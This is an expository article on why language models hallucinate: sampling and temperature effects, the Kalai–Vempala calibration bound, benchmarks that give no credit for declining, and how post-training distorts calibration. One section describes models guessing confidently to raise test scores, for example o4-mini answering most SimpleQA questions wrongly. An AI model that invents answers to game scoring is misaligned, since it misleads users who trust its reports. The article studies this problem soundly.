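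The sampling method probably accounts for some of the difference. At each step, the software kept only the 40 most likely tokens and drew from those. A misspelling with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would rarely be among them where a hundred ordinary words could come next, though it might be where the next word is nearly certain. The count also leaves out any misspelling that appeared even once in GPT-2's 7.7 billion words of training text, so it almost certainly excludes common ones such as "definately".

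GPT-2 made other mistakes more often than people did. Its new words included "752th", and it gave the weight of a device as 1,240 pounds or 735 kilograms, although 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms. When it introduced a new acronym with the full name, the letters matched the name only 28% of the time, compared with 81% in the human text. Few writers get their own organization's initials wrong, so most of these errors were GPT-2's own.

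#### Is generated text more predictable?

Lowering the temperature also removes some of the variety in people's choice of words. In the sentence about Walden Pond, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the entropy of the next word from 1.75 bits to 1.19, even though all four words were good choices.

*Entropy in Large Language Models* (Scharringhausen, 2026) compared the entropy of human and generated text. Eighteen models wrote essays on countries, capitals, apples, animals and physical constants. The estimated entropy of their output was 0.57 or 0.62 bits, depending on whether the highest temperature was included. The estimates for a collection of American English were 0.72 bits for writing and 1.26 for speech. Varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1 made little difference.

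The size of the difference is unreliable. Scharringhausen reports the results in bits per word, but the calculation appears to use sequences of up to six characters. At 5.5 characters per word, 0.72 bits per word would be only 0.13 bits per character, far below other estimates for English. The figures are more likely to be bits per character. With 45 characters, there are about 8 billion possible six-character sequences, too many to measure from millions of words. At the highest temperature, the extrapolation gave a negative entropy, which is impossible.

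The comparison also mixes genres, and hundreds of essays written to the same kind of request will resemble each other more than varied human texts do. The result is still in the direction we would expect of models that favor likely words. Temperature may have mattered little because post-training had already concentrated the models' probabilities on a few continuations.

### A stranger's birthday

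Models also write false statements that no person wrote. Suppose a parish newsletter mentions its treasurer's birthday, and a model that has never seen the newsletter or any other record of the date has to continue "Our treasurer was born on". The person who wrote the newsletter knew the date. The model achieves the lowest loss possible with its information, log₂ 365 or about 8.5 bits, by giving each of the 365 days about the same probability. At temperature 1, it then writes a wrong date about 364 times out of 365.

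This is consistent with the rule that a perfect predictor repeats errors at the human rate, because that rule applies to a predictor with the true probabilities of the text, under which the treasurer's actual birthday has a probability of 100%. A model trained on limited text can only get the overall pattern right. The dates it writes for many strangers will be spread over the year as real birthdays are, so a reader who knows none of these people won't notice the errors.

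Sampling at low temperature doesn't help either, because the model gives the correct date no more probability than the others. It will write whichever birthday is slightly more common and be wrong about almost everyone.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

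### The bound on invented facts

Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at a rate that one can estimate from its training text. The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern reveals, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that every statement in the training text is true, so the model has no human falsehoods to copy.

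The argument begins with a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed for estimating how much one has not yet seen. If 200 of 1,000 notices each report a fact that appears in no other notice, then a notice picked at random has a 20% chance of reporting a fact missing from the other 999. A new notice is in almost the same position as the one picked, so about 20% of new notices will report facts that are not in the collection.

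A calibrated model has to allow for this by putting about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore falls on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

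where n is the number of training documents.

The third term is negligible for lunches, because false combinations of person, food, place and time far outnumber true ones. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. Even if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the formula gives a rate of at least −62%, which is uninformative because a rate can't be negative.

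Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper has a version that works for birthdays. It also allows for questions and for training text in which some answers are "I don't know". With N training examples and 364 wrong answers per question, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of questions answered once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

With 100 million examples, a share of 20% and perfect calibration, the rate must be at least 18% (20% − 0.5% − 1.5%). They also proved that a calibrated model can keep the rate to about 20.1% in the same case, so the bound is nearly exact.

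#### What calibration means here

In these proofs, a model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text with that probability on average. This is a much weaker condition than having the lowest possible loss. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that if we group all statements together, even a model that gives every statement the same probability counts as calibrated.

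Minimizing log loss tends to produce this kind of calibration. Suppose a model gives a large group of statements a total probability of 60%, but they make up 80% of real text. Scaling up the whole group's probabilities would lower the loss, so training will tend to make this simple adjustment if it can.

A model could avoid hallucination by repeating only statements from its training text. But it would be badly calibrated, because it would give those statements a total probability of 100% when they make up only 80% of new text. Its log loss would also be infinite, because it would give every new fact a probability of zero.

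#### How far the result extends

Kalai and Vempala stress that their argument gives no reason to expect mistakes about facts that appear many times, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Models do make both kinds of mistake, but for other reasons, such as limited capacity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make the same distinction between spelling, which has patterns a model can learn, and birthdays, which don't. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

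*Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim about how often it does so. Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker assumptions, the error term grows with the size of the training text, so the bound eventually becomes uninformative. Beyond that size, this version of the proof no longer establishes that the model must hallucinate, though it may still do so.

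Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on facts about films, such as the actors, director and year, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which the bound allows for.

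Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. This made both the simple models and fine-tuned language models assign higher probability to facts they had seen. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a qualitative guide.

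### A model can decline to answer

The most important objection to the idea that models must hallucinate is that they can say "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, makes this objection. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers what it can using a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it predicts human text very poorly.

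A base model is unlikely to write "I don't know" in the middle of a newsletter. People rarely begin a sentence about someone's birthday and then admit they don't know the date, so a good predictor of newsletters gives that continuation almost no probability. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the 2025 bound already accounts for them.

An assistant that declines to answer is therefore badly calibrated as a predictor of what people write. It can still be well calibrated about its own answers, meaning it is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. The bound applies only to the first kind of calibration, so a developer doesn't have to make an assistant overconfident to stop it from inventing birthdays.

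Giving a model a search engine also helps, because the newsletter may be online. But many facts are not, and then the model still has to either guess or decline to answer.

### Why tests reward guessing

Assistants can decline to answer but still guess, which Kalai and colleagues attribute largely to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at the treasurer's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and declining earns nothing, so a model scores higher if it always guesses. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests in 2025, and nine gave no credit for declining.

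Their 2026 paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all the questions and got over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer, so it made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If the test takes away t/(1 − t) points for each error, someone whose answer is right with probability c earns on average

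c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only if c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so answering gains points on average only for someone who is more than 75% sure. A guess at the treasurer's birthday would lose 2.99 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

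The researchers then had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also reduced accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the penalties were stated, the same method improved every model's score.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works well for a stranger's birthday, because two guesses will rarely match. It doesn't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also notes that systematic errors can escape such checks.

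These experiments show that scoring affects which methods look best to developers. They are weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason assistants still hallucinate, since a model may also be unable to distinguish its guesses from its other answers.

### How post-training changes calibration, error and variety

Training a model with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one affects its probabilities as well as how often it declines to answer. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has 40%. The model minimizes its expected log loss by assigning them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it draws its answer from these probabilities, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

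With points for right answers only, a model that writes A with probability a earns on average

0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) = 0.4 + 0.2a

The best choice is a = 1, which means always writing A. The reward therefore raises the model's accuracy from 52% to 60%. It also makes the model less calibrated, because a probability of 100% for A is far too high, and less varied, because the model never writes B.

#### Evidence from trained models

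Tests of real models fit this pattern. Kalai and Vempala reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but afterward they did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on instructions and human feedback harms calibration even when accuracy improves. It also reports that these models are much more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it.

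*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a similar effect in reasoning models, where reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration and increases hallucination.

Multiple-choice tests fix the wording of each answer, but the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways. To measure a model's confidence in such an answer, researchers can ask the same question many times and group the responses by meaning. If 80% of the responses name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 80%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration this way for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated, even though they had been trained only to predict tokens. Post-training could break this calibration.

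Reasoning step by step before answering could also break calibration. According to the paper, a base model is calibrated when it can predict how likely each answer is before it starts to write. With a long calculation, the likely answers may become clear only as the model works through the steps.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the wording of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. The paper suggests that post-training may have fitted the model too closely to particular phrasings. It also cites earlier findings that training on human feedback can "collapse" a model's output, so that most of the probability falls on a few answers.

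A collapsed model can answer very consistently when we repeat a question and still change its answer when we reword the question. Repeated sampling would therefore overstate its certainty.

#### Which errors post-training can remove

Post-training and low temperature both concentrate a model's probabilities, but low temperature always favors the most common answer, while post-training can favor a rare one. In the example where 70% of writers share a wrong answer, rewarding the right answer could raise its probability from 30% to nearly 100%. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which fits the TruthfulQA results.

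This works only if the people or programs giving the rewards recognize the right answer. If they share the misconception, the reward will strengthen it. On facts the model has no way of knowing, such as the treasurer's birthday, rewarding right answers can at most teach it to guess, while rewarding it for declining to answer could teach it to say it doesn't know.

Developers can also reward calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* proposes having a model answer each question several times and adding a second reward to the usual one for correctness. A right answer earns more if it agrees with the model's other answers, and a wrong answer earns more if it disagrees. The model then learns to be consistent where it is right and to vary its answers where it is wrong, so a user who asks twice can tell the difference. For a widespread misconception, this means training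 the model to stop giving the answer most writers would give.
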